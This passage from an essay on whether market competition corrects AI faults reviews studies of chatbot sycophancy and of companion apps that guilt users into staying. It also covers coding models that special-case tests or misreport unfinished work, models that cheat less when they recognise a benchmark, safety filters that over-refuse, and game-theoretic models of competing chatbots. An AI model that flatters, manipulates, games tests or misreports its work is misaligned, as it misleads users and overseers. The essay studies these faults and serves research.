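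The experiments had no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues considered adding a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a different objection in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*. Simanaitis (2026) quotes both the letter and the reply in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Meng argued that humans flatter each other too, so highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to how people give advice in person. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users. Cheng and colleagues answered that they had chosen advisers with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a chatbot to be a neutral outsider. They added that judgments from paid online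 workers gave similar results. They left open whether close friends would take the user's side more often than strangers do. Meng's point about humans weakens the comparison between models and people, but not the experiments, which compared two versions of a chatbot.

### Three weeks of flattery

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people in total. The experiments included a neutral assistant, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

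The first three studies dealt with single conversations. Participants said they would rather get emotional support and recognition from friends and family than from AI. But those who talked to a flattering assistant rated it higher on both than others rated a neutral one, though no higher on practical advice. Afterward, they expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem, and felt less need to talk about it further.

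In the fourth experiment, 1,364 people either used no chatbot or had 12 conversations over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant. The researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the flattering assistant were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

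This is a small difference on a secondary measure, and the researchers did not find several other effects they looked for. The flattering assistant did not reduce the time people spent with others, make them less humble about their opinions or change their emotional well-being. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with it did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did. So a few weeks of flattery seem to do modest harm to an ordinary user. A user whose satisfaction falls by a fifth of a point probably won't notice, and is even less likely to blame a chatbot that seems understanding.

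*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the four-week OpenAI and MIT trial that gave OpenAI's researchers the idea of suggesting breaks. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about, but not how much the chatbot flattered them. People who spent more time with it ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

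The participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. On average, loneliness fell slightly over the month, as did contact with other people. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the researchers could not tell whether these changes were caused by ChatGPT or by something else, such as the holidays.

A shorter study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), reports a more favorable result. Over one week, people felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot. Loneliness fell in the control group too, but on most days the chatbot users were less lonely after their session than the control group was. Both studies' findings could be true, since a conversation can cheer someone up for the evening even if a habit of such conversations leaves them lonelier. If so, users will notice the benefit much more easily than the harm.

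### Which assistant people choose

In Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth experiment, 500 people each described a personal problem, had a three-turn conversation about it with each of the three assistants, and then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The assistants were unlabeled and came in random order. Of the participants, 54.6 percent chose the flattering one, well above the third expected by chance.

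People who chose the flattering assistant were more likely than others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it was the most objective. People therefore got what they were looking for, and anyone who considers feeling understood a real benefit could call this a market working well. But they chose after three turns, before they could know how the advice would turn out.

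The other 227 people chose an assistant that did not flatter them. A company that ignores a group that large could lose many customers if those people care enough to leave.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether adding flattery to a current model makes people like it more. They gave GPT-5.4-mini instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also used it without any of these instructions. They measured its accuracy by having a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer:

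| Version | Correct answers at the end of the argument |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as the four-day workweek with one of the versions. The objective version received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the version without special instructions, and they were much less accurate under pressure.

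These ratings would give a company no reason to make the model more flattering, but some reason not to make it less flattering. In a second study, 198 people used the versions of the model to get feedback on emails they had written. A grader found no detectable difference in the quality of the finished emails, so users would have had no reason to favor one version for producing better emails.

It is less clear whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the objective version expressed it, since the instructions changed both. If they disliked only the manner, a company could keep the accuracy and make the criticism kinder. But in the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which varied tone and approval separately, approval made people more willing to return and a warm tone did not. That experiment used a single reply to an imagined conflict, however, and a tactful but critical chatbot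 might do better when people use it for longer.

### Whether users notice, and whether they mind

Many users notice when a chatbot flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Some users became suspicious when ChatGPT praised every question. Others asked the same thing in different ways and watched the answer change, or compared ChatGPT's answer with those from Claude or Gemini.

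One user who relied on ChatGPT for a startup proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Noshin and colleagues quote the same user describing a custom instruction that made ChatGPT push back and a switch to Grok, a rival chatbot. The optimistic argument depends on customers like this, who detect the fault, object to it and move to a competitor. Other users wrote custom instructions too, learned to skip the compliments, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

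But about as many people liked the behavior as disliked it. The researchers estimate that 9.96 percent of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or related behavior and 9.46 percent were negative. They counted by matching words against lists, a crude method, and people who post on such a forum are not typical users. Even so, with opinion this divided, a company can't tell from complaints alone which change its customers want. Some users who were dealing with trauma or isolation defended ChatGPT's constant support and said it had helped them. One critic said it had made their anxiety worse, and another lost all motivation for a project after realizing that their confidence in it had come from flattery.

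*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzes real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, so it includes users who haven't noticed sycophancy and are mostly missing from forum posts about it. AI classifiers picked out 7,200 conversations in which Claude was at moderate or high risk of distorting a user's view of reality. Flattering agreement was the most common way this happened, well ahead of invented facts. Users typically asked for the agreement and built on it, and rarely checked whether it was right.

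Actual harm was very rare, and whether users regretted it depended on how quickly they found out. In one group of about 50 cases, people came to believe conspiracy theories and other false ideas that Claude had endorsed, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still believed the ideas and expressed no regret. In another group of about 50, people sent messages that Claude had written or coached to partners, relatives and former partners, and many regretted it immediately. Someone who sends a bad message soon gets an angry reply, but someone with a false belief may never get such a signal. That makes the advice behind the belief a credence good, meaning one whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it.

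Noticing the flattery may not protect people from it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Throughout the conversation, some saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The warning lowered their trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.15. It had no clear effect on how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make peace. A company that displayed this banner might lose a few customers without helping the rest.

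Anat Perry, a social psychologist who wrote *Science*'s commentary on the work of Cheng and colleagues, told Scientific American that people see more of the subtle flattery the longer they work with a chatbot, "and it makes us feel good" (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*).

### When users try to say goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and most earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps and said goodbye after four exchanges. On five of the apps, the chatbot used an emotional appeal to delay the user in an average of 37.4 percent of conversations. It might complain that the user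 was leaving too soon, claim to be lonely or hint at a secret.

The rates ranged from 59 percent on PolyBuzz to 13.5 percent on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, made no such appeals, so the technology does not make them unavoidable. The audit can't show whether companies designed the appeals or the chatbots picked them up in training. Advertising alone does not explain the differences, since both PolyBuzz and Chai carried ads.

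De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a polite farewell or one of five appeals to stay, and people could then leave or keep talking. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these appeals or a neutral farewell, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

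| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Stated likelihood of quitting (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too early | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

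All five appeals kept people talking for longer. The hint worked by making people curious, and the others worked partly by making them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the longer conversations. In a repeat of the experiment, people who received the hint reported no more enjoyment than people who got a polite farewell. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the user said again that they wanted to leave.

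In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a moreish feed, a video company can't tell when a user has watched as much as they want. A chatbot user who says goodbye does signal that point, but De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in only 12 to 23 percent of conversations across three chatbot datasets. Farewells were more common in long conversations.

The last column of the table shows which appeals might drive customers away. If people do what they say, a company that pleads or threatens will lose users, so it has a commercial reason to stop. The hint kept people longest and did not make them more likely to say they would quit. Competition could therefore remove the crudest appeals and leave the most effective one in place, much as OpenAI withdrew HH but kept GG, which flattered less.

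### Whether anyone counts the users who leave

Most of this evidence concerns what people say they will do. The 13 percent increase that Cheng and colleagues found was in the average answer to a survey question, not in the number of people who came back. Intentions and behavior can also conflict. The chatbot that "grabbed" users kept them talking four times as long as a polite one did, yet readers of the same exchange were the most likely to say they would quit.

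The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to measuring retention. About 16 percent of the people with an assistant failed to complete all 12 conversations, and the rate did not differ detectably between the flattering, neutral and challenging versions. Naveed and Fain found that people exchanged about the same number of messages with each of their versions. Neither study found evidence that flattery keeps people using a chatbot, but both paid participants, and Ibrahim and colleagues added a $10 bonus for finishing, so participants had a reason to continue that ordinary users don't have.

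The best evidence that flattery retains people is still OpenAI's A/B test of HH, in which users of HH reportedly came back more often. The test was short, and HH differed from other versions in other ways besides flattery.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers have little reason to look further than ratings of single answers, which are plentiful and easy to collect, while learning whether someone later regretted a piece of advice requires contacting them again. They want every provider to offer an optional mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term well-being. In this mode, a user could ask the assistant to coach and challenge them. This would suit many of the 45 percent who turned down the flattering assistant, but it would not help people who prefer flattery and are harmed by it.

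Even if a clear majority of users prefer the flattering assistant, a balanced one could be more profitable. Suppose a company has 1,000 users and can offer only one version. As in the experiment, 546 prefer flattery, and suppose the other 454 all prefer a balanced assistant. If 5 percent of the people who get the wrong version leave, the company loses about 23 users by flattering and 27 by not flattering, so the choice hardly matters. If the people who dislike flattery feel more strongly and 10 percent of them leave, the company loses 45 users by flattering and should stop, even though most of its customers enjoy it. The longest of these chatbot experiments lasted four weeks, but a developer could learn the real rates by giving random users a less flattering version for a year, as Facebook did with fewer notifications.

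## Faults that paying customers noticed and AI firms reduced, 2023 to 2026

When a coding model writes a program that doesn't work, customers find out when the program breaks, and they are usually paying for the model. Flattery is harder to detect as a business problem, and a company may need a year-long experiment to learn whether it drives users away. Faults that paying customers readily notice are therefore the best evidence for the argument that markets correct misaligned AI. Several have shrunk a lot since 2023, though progress on one has stalled in places and another has partly come back.

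### Code that only passes the tests

Suppose the cooking app's programmers ask a model for code that adjusts recipes to the number of guests. They supply three tests, in which a recipe that uses two eggs for four people should use three for six, four for eight and six for twelve. The model can write code that does the arithmetic, or code that checks for those three cases and returns 3, 4 or 6. Both versions pass the tests, but the second fails for ten guests.

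Anthropic calls such shortcuts hard-coding or special-casing in its report on the Claude 4 models, in a passage that Taucher (2025) quoted to other programmers. They are forms of *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies the rules of a task but defeats its purpose.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the safety report for a model released in February 2025, discussed this fault. The model usually tried several honest solutions first. If they failed, it sometimes returned the expected answers or rewrote the tests. Programmers complained. In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude 4 and said the new models were 65 percent less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take such shortcuts on tasks susceptible to them.

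Later progress was less even. Anthropic also gives its models coding tasks that have no honest solution, so any model that passes the tests must have cheated. The table shows how often four later models cheated on these tasks.

| Model | No special instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
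| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, gives the figures for that model and Opus 4.6. The rest come from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7. Every rate is a multiple of 2.5 percent, which suggests about 40 attempts per model. If so, 45 and 37.5 percent differ by only three attempts, and the first column shows no clear improvement. The second column is more encouraging because Opus 4.7 cheated much less when told not to. A customer who knew to add that instruction therefore got a better product.

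The table is hard to extend back to early 2025, partly because Anthropic (2025) corrected its first figures for Claude 4 on this test.

Anthropic made more progress on a related fault, false reports of finished work. In one test, a model has to summarize a coding session in which tests failed and some features were never built. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, did so 4.6 percent of the time, according to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that went through Anthropic's report. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, did so 6.0 percent of the time and was more likely to pass off a real bug as a design decision.

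Outside tests also suggest that cheating has fallen recently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on a new benchmark, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, Opus 5.5. It described its results as very tentative. Worryingly, on a task where Fable 5.2 cheated 34 percent of the time, adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark cut the rate to 7 percent, while the same sentence made almost no difference to Fable 5.1.

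Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from models that behave better when they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) raises the same concern about Anthropic's own audits. Anthropic's analysis indicated that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent of those for Opus 5.5. But the analysis didn't establish how much that awareness changed the models' behavior, or in which direction.

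Models from companies other than Anthropic also have this fault. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity exercises and found that nearly all cheated. Stricter instructions greatly reduced the cheating but did not end it.

### Invented references and wrong answers

In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The opposing lawyers had searched for the decisions and could not find them. Anyone can check a reference this way. The Stanford study of known weaknesses found that by late 2026 the newest models almost never invented one. Web search probably helped, because a chatbot that can look up a source doesn't have to rely on memory.

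Wrong answers from memory are harder to catch and have not fallen as steadily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which models answer factual questions without looking anything up. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its score adjusted for wrong answers was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

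Suppose an old model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and says it doesn't know the other 40. A new one gets 55 right and 16 wrong. The new model's score rises from 50 to 55 if a buyer counts only right answers, but falls slightly, from 40 to 39, if the buyer subtracts the wrong ones. The new model may suit someone who checks every answer, since a wrong one wastes only a little of their time. Someone who can't check will believe six more false statements than before. Buyers who want different things therefore push the company in opposite directions.

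### Refusals that fell and came back

Chatbots also used to refuse many harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" (stop) a running process. Customers notice a refusal at once and can ask a competitor's chatbot the same question. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said it had reduced needless refusals by 45 percent.

The fault partly returned in June 2026 with Fable 5. Anthropic had added filters to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, but expected them to trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. They affected people working in those fields much more. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures lowered the model's score on a graduate-level science test from 93.18 percent to 55.56 percent, and its rank from second to 94th.

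By September, Anthropic had reduced the false alarms, but Fable 5.1's filters still triggered more readily than Opus 5's. The company had kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. Anthropic's customer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, still lists refusals and "caution that builds up" among the behaviors to work around.

In this case, commercial pressure conflicted with safety. Customers wanted fewer refusals, but most of the people whom a cyberattack or a biological weapon would harm are not Anthropic's customers. A company that responded only to complaints and lost sales would have loosened the filters further. Anthropic accepted the complaints and lost sales instead, so a fault can also persist because a company has a good reason to keep it.

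### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

Outside chatbots, the failure of the robotaxi company Cruise looks like a case of the market punishing an unsafe product. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding.

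The financial penalty was enormous, and other companies surely noticed. But the penalty began with a regulator's decision, not with passengers choosing Waymo, and General Motors might have kept paying if robotaxis had been closer to profitable. The case shows that a visible accident can ruin a company when a regulator has the power to act on it, but it is much weaker evidence that customers can do this by themselves.

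### What buyers can check

The faults that declined most in chatbots and coding models are ones that buyers can detect, by running the code or looking up the reference. These faults also hurt the buyers themselves, who may lose a day of work or have to pay a fine. And buyers can switch, since a programmer who pays by usage can often send the next task to a different company's model.

Code also has qualities that buyers can't easily check. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports a November 2026 test of whether the model's code worked and was secure. Compared with Fable 5.1, the new model cost 72 percent less to run on the tasks and took a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 7.2. About 65 percent of its solutions worked, but only 37 percent were secure, which was no better than before. Endor Labs sells security tools, so it has an interest in finding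 insecure code. Still, the theory of credence goods would predict this pattern, because customers see the bill and the waiting time for every task but may not discover a security hole until someone exploits it, if ever.

Flattery doesn't always please customers either. In July 2025 a programmer filed a bug report because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, kept replying "You're absolutely right!", and many other users endorsed the complaint. When someone is wrong about why a program crashes, an assistant that agrees wastes their time, and they find out when the program crashes again. The same person might enjoy hearing that they were right about a quarrel with their sister. Whether the market corrects sycophancy may therefore depend on the situation. It has a better chance where the user will soon find out that the flattering answer was wrong.

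In business software, the buyer and the user are often different people. If a bank builds a customer service chatbot on Claude, the bank writes the system prompt and its customers talk to the chatbot. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked it to state falsehoods, if it judged the harm to be low. The bank may see that as good service. Customers who are told the falsehoods have no contract with Anthropic and can punish it only indirectly, by leaving the bank.

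### Usage fees, subscriptions and advertising

A company's pricing also affects how much it gains by keeping people talking. Anthropic sells much of its service by the *token*, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens the customer sends and $40 per million the model writes. OpenAI combines usage fees with subscriptions and, since February 2026, advertising in ChatGPT.

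Suppose a chatbot user sends 300 messages a month, and each costs the company one cent to answer. Flattery leads the user to send 360. If nobody joins or leaves, the company's monthly profit changes like this:

| Source of revenue | Profit without flattery | Profit with flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription of $20 | $17.00 | $16.40 |
| Usage fee of 3 cents per message | $6.00 | $7.20 |
| Advertising worth 1.5 cents per message | $1.50 | $1.80 |

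The subscription company loses money when people talk longer, but flattery is still profitable if it increases the number of subscribers by 4 percent. Subscriptions therefore don't remove the incentive to flatter, because the company earns money by keeping customers, whether or not they talk much.

Usage fees and advertising both reward longer conversations, but a customer who pays by usage sees the monthly bill rise from $9.00 to $10.80 and may ask what the extra money bought. The user of an ad-funded chatbot gives up more time and attention, but is less likely to notice because there is no bill.

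### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its ads on January 16, 2026. Goldman (2026) reports that they would appear below ChatGPT's answers for U.S. users on the free plan or the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI kept the enterprise version free of ads. Two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, though it already showed them alongside AI answers in its search engine. In February, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads. It argued that advertising would reward the company for the time people spend with Claude, even though the most useful conversation might be a short one.

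OpenAI set rules for itself. It said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* lists others:

- OpenAI does not share conversations with advertisers.
- Users can turn off personalized ads or delete the data behind them.
- OpenAI will always offer a plan without ads, though it may extend ads to other paid plans.

In October, OpenAI explained how it chooses ads for ChatGPT. A language model interprets what the user wants from the whole conversation, not only the last message, and an auction follows (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) adds that this process runs separately from the system that writes the replies. The separation makes it harder for an advertiser to pay for a more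 favorable answer. But OpenAI could still train the reply model in ways that bring people back more often, and those visits are worth more to the company once each can carry an ad.

ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualized ad revenue at $1 billion on August 31. In December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a peak that may not last (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's total annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, so ads brought in roughly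 4 to 6 percent of it.

OpenAI expects that share to grow. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in the spring to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, when it hoped to have 2.75 billion weekly users. It will almost certainly miss the first target, since ads would have brought in less than that even at a steady $2 billion a year since February. The 2030 target is about $36 per weekly user per year, compared with about $2 at the rate before the holidays. To reach it, OpenAI would have to charge more for each ad, show more ads, or persuade people to use ChatGPT more.

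### Whether advertising rewards flattery

Ad revenue may depend less on time spent in ChatGPT than in a feed. OpenAI promotes its ads by telling advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. One question about which oven to buy could be worth more than an hour of conversation about a breakup. But these ads create an incentive to flatter, because a person whose kitchen plans have just been warmly praised is probably a better prospect for an oven company than one who has heard that the old oven is fine.

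So far, the evidence doesn't show that advertising makes chatbots more sycophantic. OpenAI released and withdrew its most flattering version of GPT-4o nine months before it announced any ads, though it already cared how often users came back. In the *FIGS* benchmark of September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash flattered users more than twice as often as GPT-6 Astra, although ChatGPT had ads and Google had said in January that it planned none for Gemini. Advertising didn't explain the differences among companion apps either.

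Claude fits the opposite theory better. Anthropic charges for usage and has rejected ads, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic of ten models in an October comparison. But the companies also train their models differently and hire different people, and Google earns most of its money from advertising in its other products, so a comparison of three companies can't separate these causes.

A better test would follow one company as its advertising grows. If OpenAI measured sycophancy the same way in each new default model and published the scores, outsiders could see whether sycophancy rose with the share of revenue from ads. OpenAI published such a score for GPT-5, before it began selling ads, but not for the default models of August 2026.

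## Whether competition between AI providers helps: models and simulations of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic differ in too many ways for a comparison of their chatbots to isolate the effect of advertising or competition. Some researchers have therefore studied competition with mathematical models and simulated customers. Competition turns biased chatbots into good advisers in some of their results and makes them worse in others. The outcome depends mostly on how the companies' biases relate to one another and on what users can find out.

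### How opposite biases can cancel

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a medical chatbot sponsored by a drug company. The company wants patients to get good treatment, but it also wants doctors to prescribe its own drugs. A doctor who could use only this chatbot would get slanted advice. But if every drug company sponsors a chatbot, the companies' preferences for their own drugs cancel out in the average, leaving the interest in good treatment that they share with the doctor.

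The paper models this idea as a game. Each company first commits to a chatbot, meaning a fixed rule for answering. The user learns how all the chatbots behave, talks to them and then acts. The chatbots know facts that the user doesn't, and each company's payoff depends on those facts and on what the user does. Collina and colleagues study the game's Nash equilibria, in which no company could do better by changing only its own chatbot.

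Their central condition is that there are weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

|Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*. Here *U*ᵢ is company *i*'s payoff, *u* is the user's payoff, and ε is the largest mismatch allowed. In other words, some weighted mix of the companies' interests must come close to the user's interests, even if no single company does.

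Suppose a cook asks two companies' chatbots whether to buy a gas or an electric oven, and each kind is equally likely to suit the kitchen. If the cook buys the right oven, the cook and both companies each get 0.4. Each company also gets 0.6 if the cook buys the kind it favors.

| Oven that suits the kitchen | Oven bought | Cook | Company favoring gas | Company favoring electric | Companies' average |
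|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Gas | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Gas | Electric | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Electric | Gas | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Electric | Electric | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The companies' average is always exactly 0.3 more than the cook's payoff, so the condition holds with ε equal to zero.

Neither company would be a good adviser without a competitor. The company favoring gas gets 0.8 on average if the cook always buys gas, but only 0.7 if the cook always buys the right oven, so it would recommend gas to everyone. Its competitor would then get 0.2. The competitor can win over the cook and raise its own payoff to 0.7 by offering honest advice. The gas company can't win the cook back, because no advice is better for the cook than honest advice.

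Bad advice can't last in this example. The two companies' payoffs add up to 1.4 when the cook always chooses well and to less otherwise. So if the cook is choosing badly, at least one company gets less than 0.7 and would gain by switching to honesty. Collina and colleagues prove more generally that in every equilibrium, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned chatbot.

Opposite biases are not enough by themselves to ensure honest advice. If the companies cared only about which oven the cook bought, and not about whether it suited the kitchen, their average payoff would be the same in all four rows, so neither could be relied on to switch to honesty.

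### When both chatbots flatter

Suppose a user asks two companies' chatbots about a business plan, and 60 percent of such plans are good. Going ahead with a good plan or dropping a bad one is worth 0.4 to the user and to each company. Each company also gets 0.6 if the user goes ahead, because people who hear their plan is good are more likely to come back.

| Advice | User's average payoff | Each company's average payoff |
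|---|---|---|
| Praise every plan | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Judge every plan honestly | 0.40 | 0.76 |

A company that switched to honesty would win over the user but lower its own payoff, so both keep praising. Every weighted mix of their interests includes the full 0.6 bonus for going ahead. The best mix differs from the user's payoff by 0.3, and the theorem guarantees the user only 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Adding ten more companies with the same bias would not help, just as adding rivals in the hotel example did not get any hotel to disclose its fees.

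It also doesn't help if some companies flatter less than others, unless one hardly flatters at all. Mild flattery can't cancel strong flattery because the weights can't be negative. That would take a company with the opposite fault, such as one whose chatbot is too critical.

One reason for optimism is that companies earn money when users choose them, which the model leaves out. Suppose each user also brings 0.2 to the company whose chatbot they choose, and users split evenly between identical chatbots. Two flattering companies would then get 0.94 each, but either would get 0.96 by switching to honesty. Competition would remove the flattery if users can tell which chatbot is honest and prefer it.

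Collina and colleagues suggest that their condition might also hold if every company tries to serve the user but misses in a different random direction, so that the errors average out. By their formula, 254 companies would be enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95 percent probability when there are two actions and two states of the world. Fewer might be enough, since the formula weights all companies equally. But the errors have to be independent and centered on what the user wants. Flattery probably doesn't meet this requirement, because developers train on similar ratings and sometimes on the output of one another's chatbots.

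### How much the theorem asks of users and companies

The basic theorem assumes that users consult every chatbot, use each one as well as possible and draw the right conclusions. It also assumes that an aligned chatbot could tell them the best action.

In a second version, the user sometimes makes mistakes. They report their beliefs honestly and choose action *a* with a probability proportional to *e*^(λμₐ), where μₐ is how good the action seems and λ measures how reliably they pick the better option. If λ is 10, a cook who knows which oven is right buys it 98 percent of the time. These mistakes lower the user's average payoff by at most ln(*n*)/λ, where *n* is the number of possible actions.

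This version also requires that the user's knowledge overlap with the chatbots', rather than the two being useful only in combination. Even then, with two possible actions, it takes about 60 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the truth 90 percent of the time. That is the worst case, and real conversations might need far fewer rounds.

The third version is closest to how businesses buy AI. The user tries all the chatbots, works out which is best on average and then uses only that one, as in the oven example. The same bound of 2ε holds, without assumptions about what each party knows.

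In all three versions, the companies have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show why with the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defense attorney. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge gets 2 points for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Suppose each lawyer acts as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information would convict. The defense attorney reveals just enough to get every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones acquitted. The lawyers' biases cancel perfectly, so the condition holds, but the judge averages 5/3 points instead of 2, which is no better than convicting everyone without listening. Someone who asks three chatbots the same question may be in a similar position if the companies designed them for people who ask only one.

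### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of biased models can match a person's values. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, treated these ratings as the user's values, and made 100 imperfect copies by rewording the instructions. The best weighted mix of the copies had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single copy. In a similar test with real people's average movie ratings, the reduction was 71 to 75 percent. Mixes of nine language models' answers also matched individual Americans' survey answers better than any single model's answers did.

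These tests make the condition easier to meet, because rewording instructions scatters errors in many directions. They also measure average error, while the theorem depends on the largest error. The results make the condition plausible for tastes and political opinions, where models differ, but the tests did not cover a fault that all the models share.

The researchers also simulated small markets of up to six companies. The user never did worse than the theorem predicts, and adding a second company usually helped considerably.

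### Serving many users at once

Real chatbots serve many people who want different things. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, ask whether competition can serve all of them. The answer depends partly on whether a company can treat each user differently.

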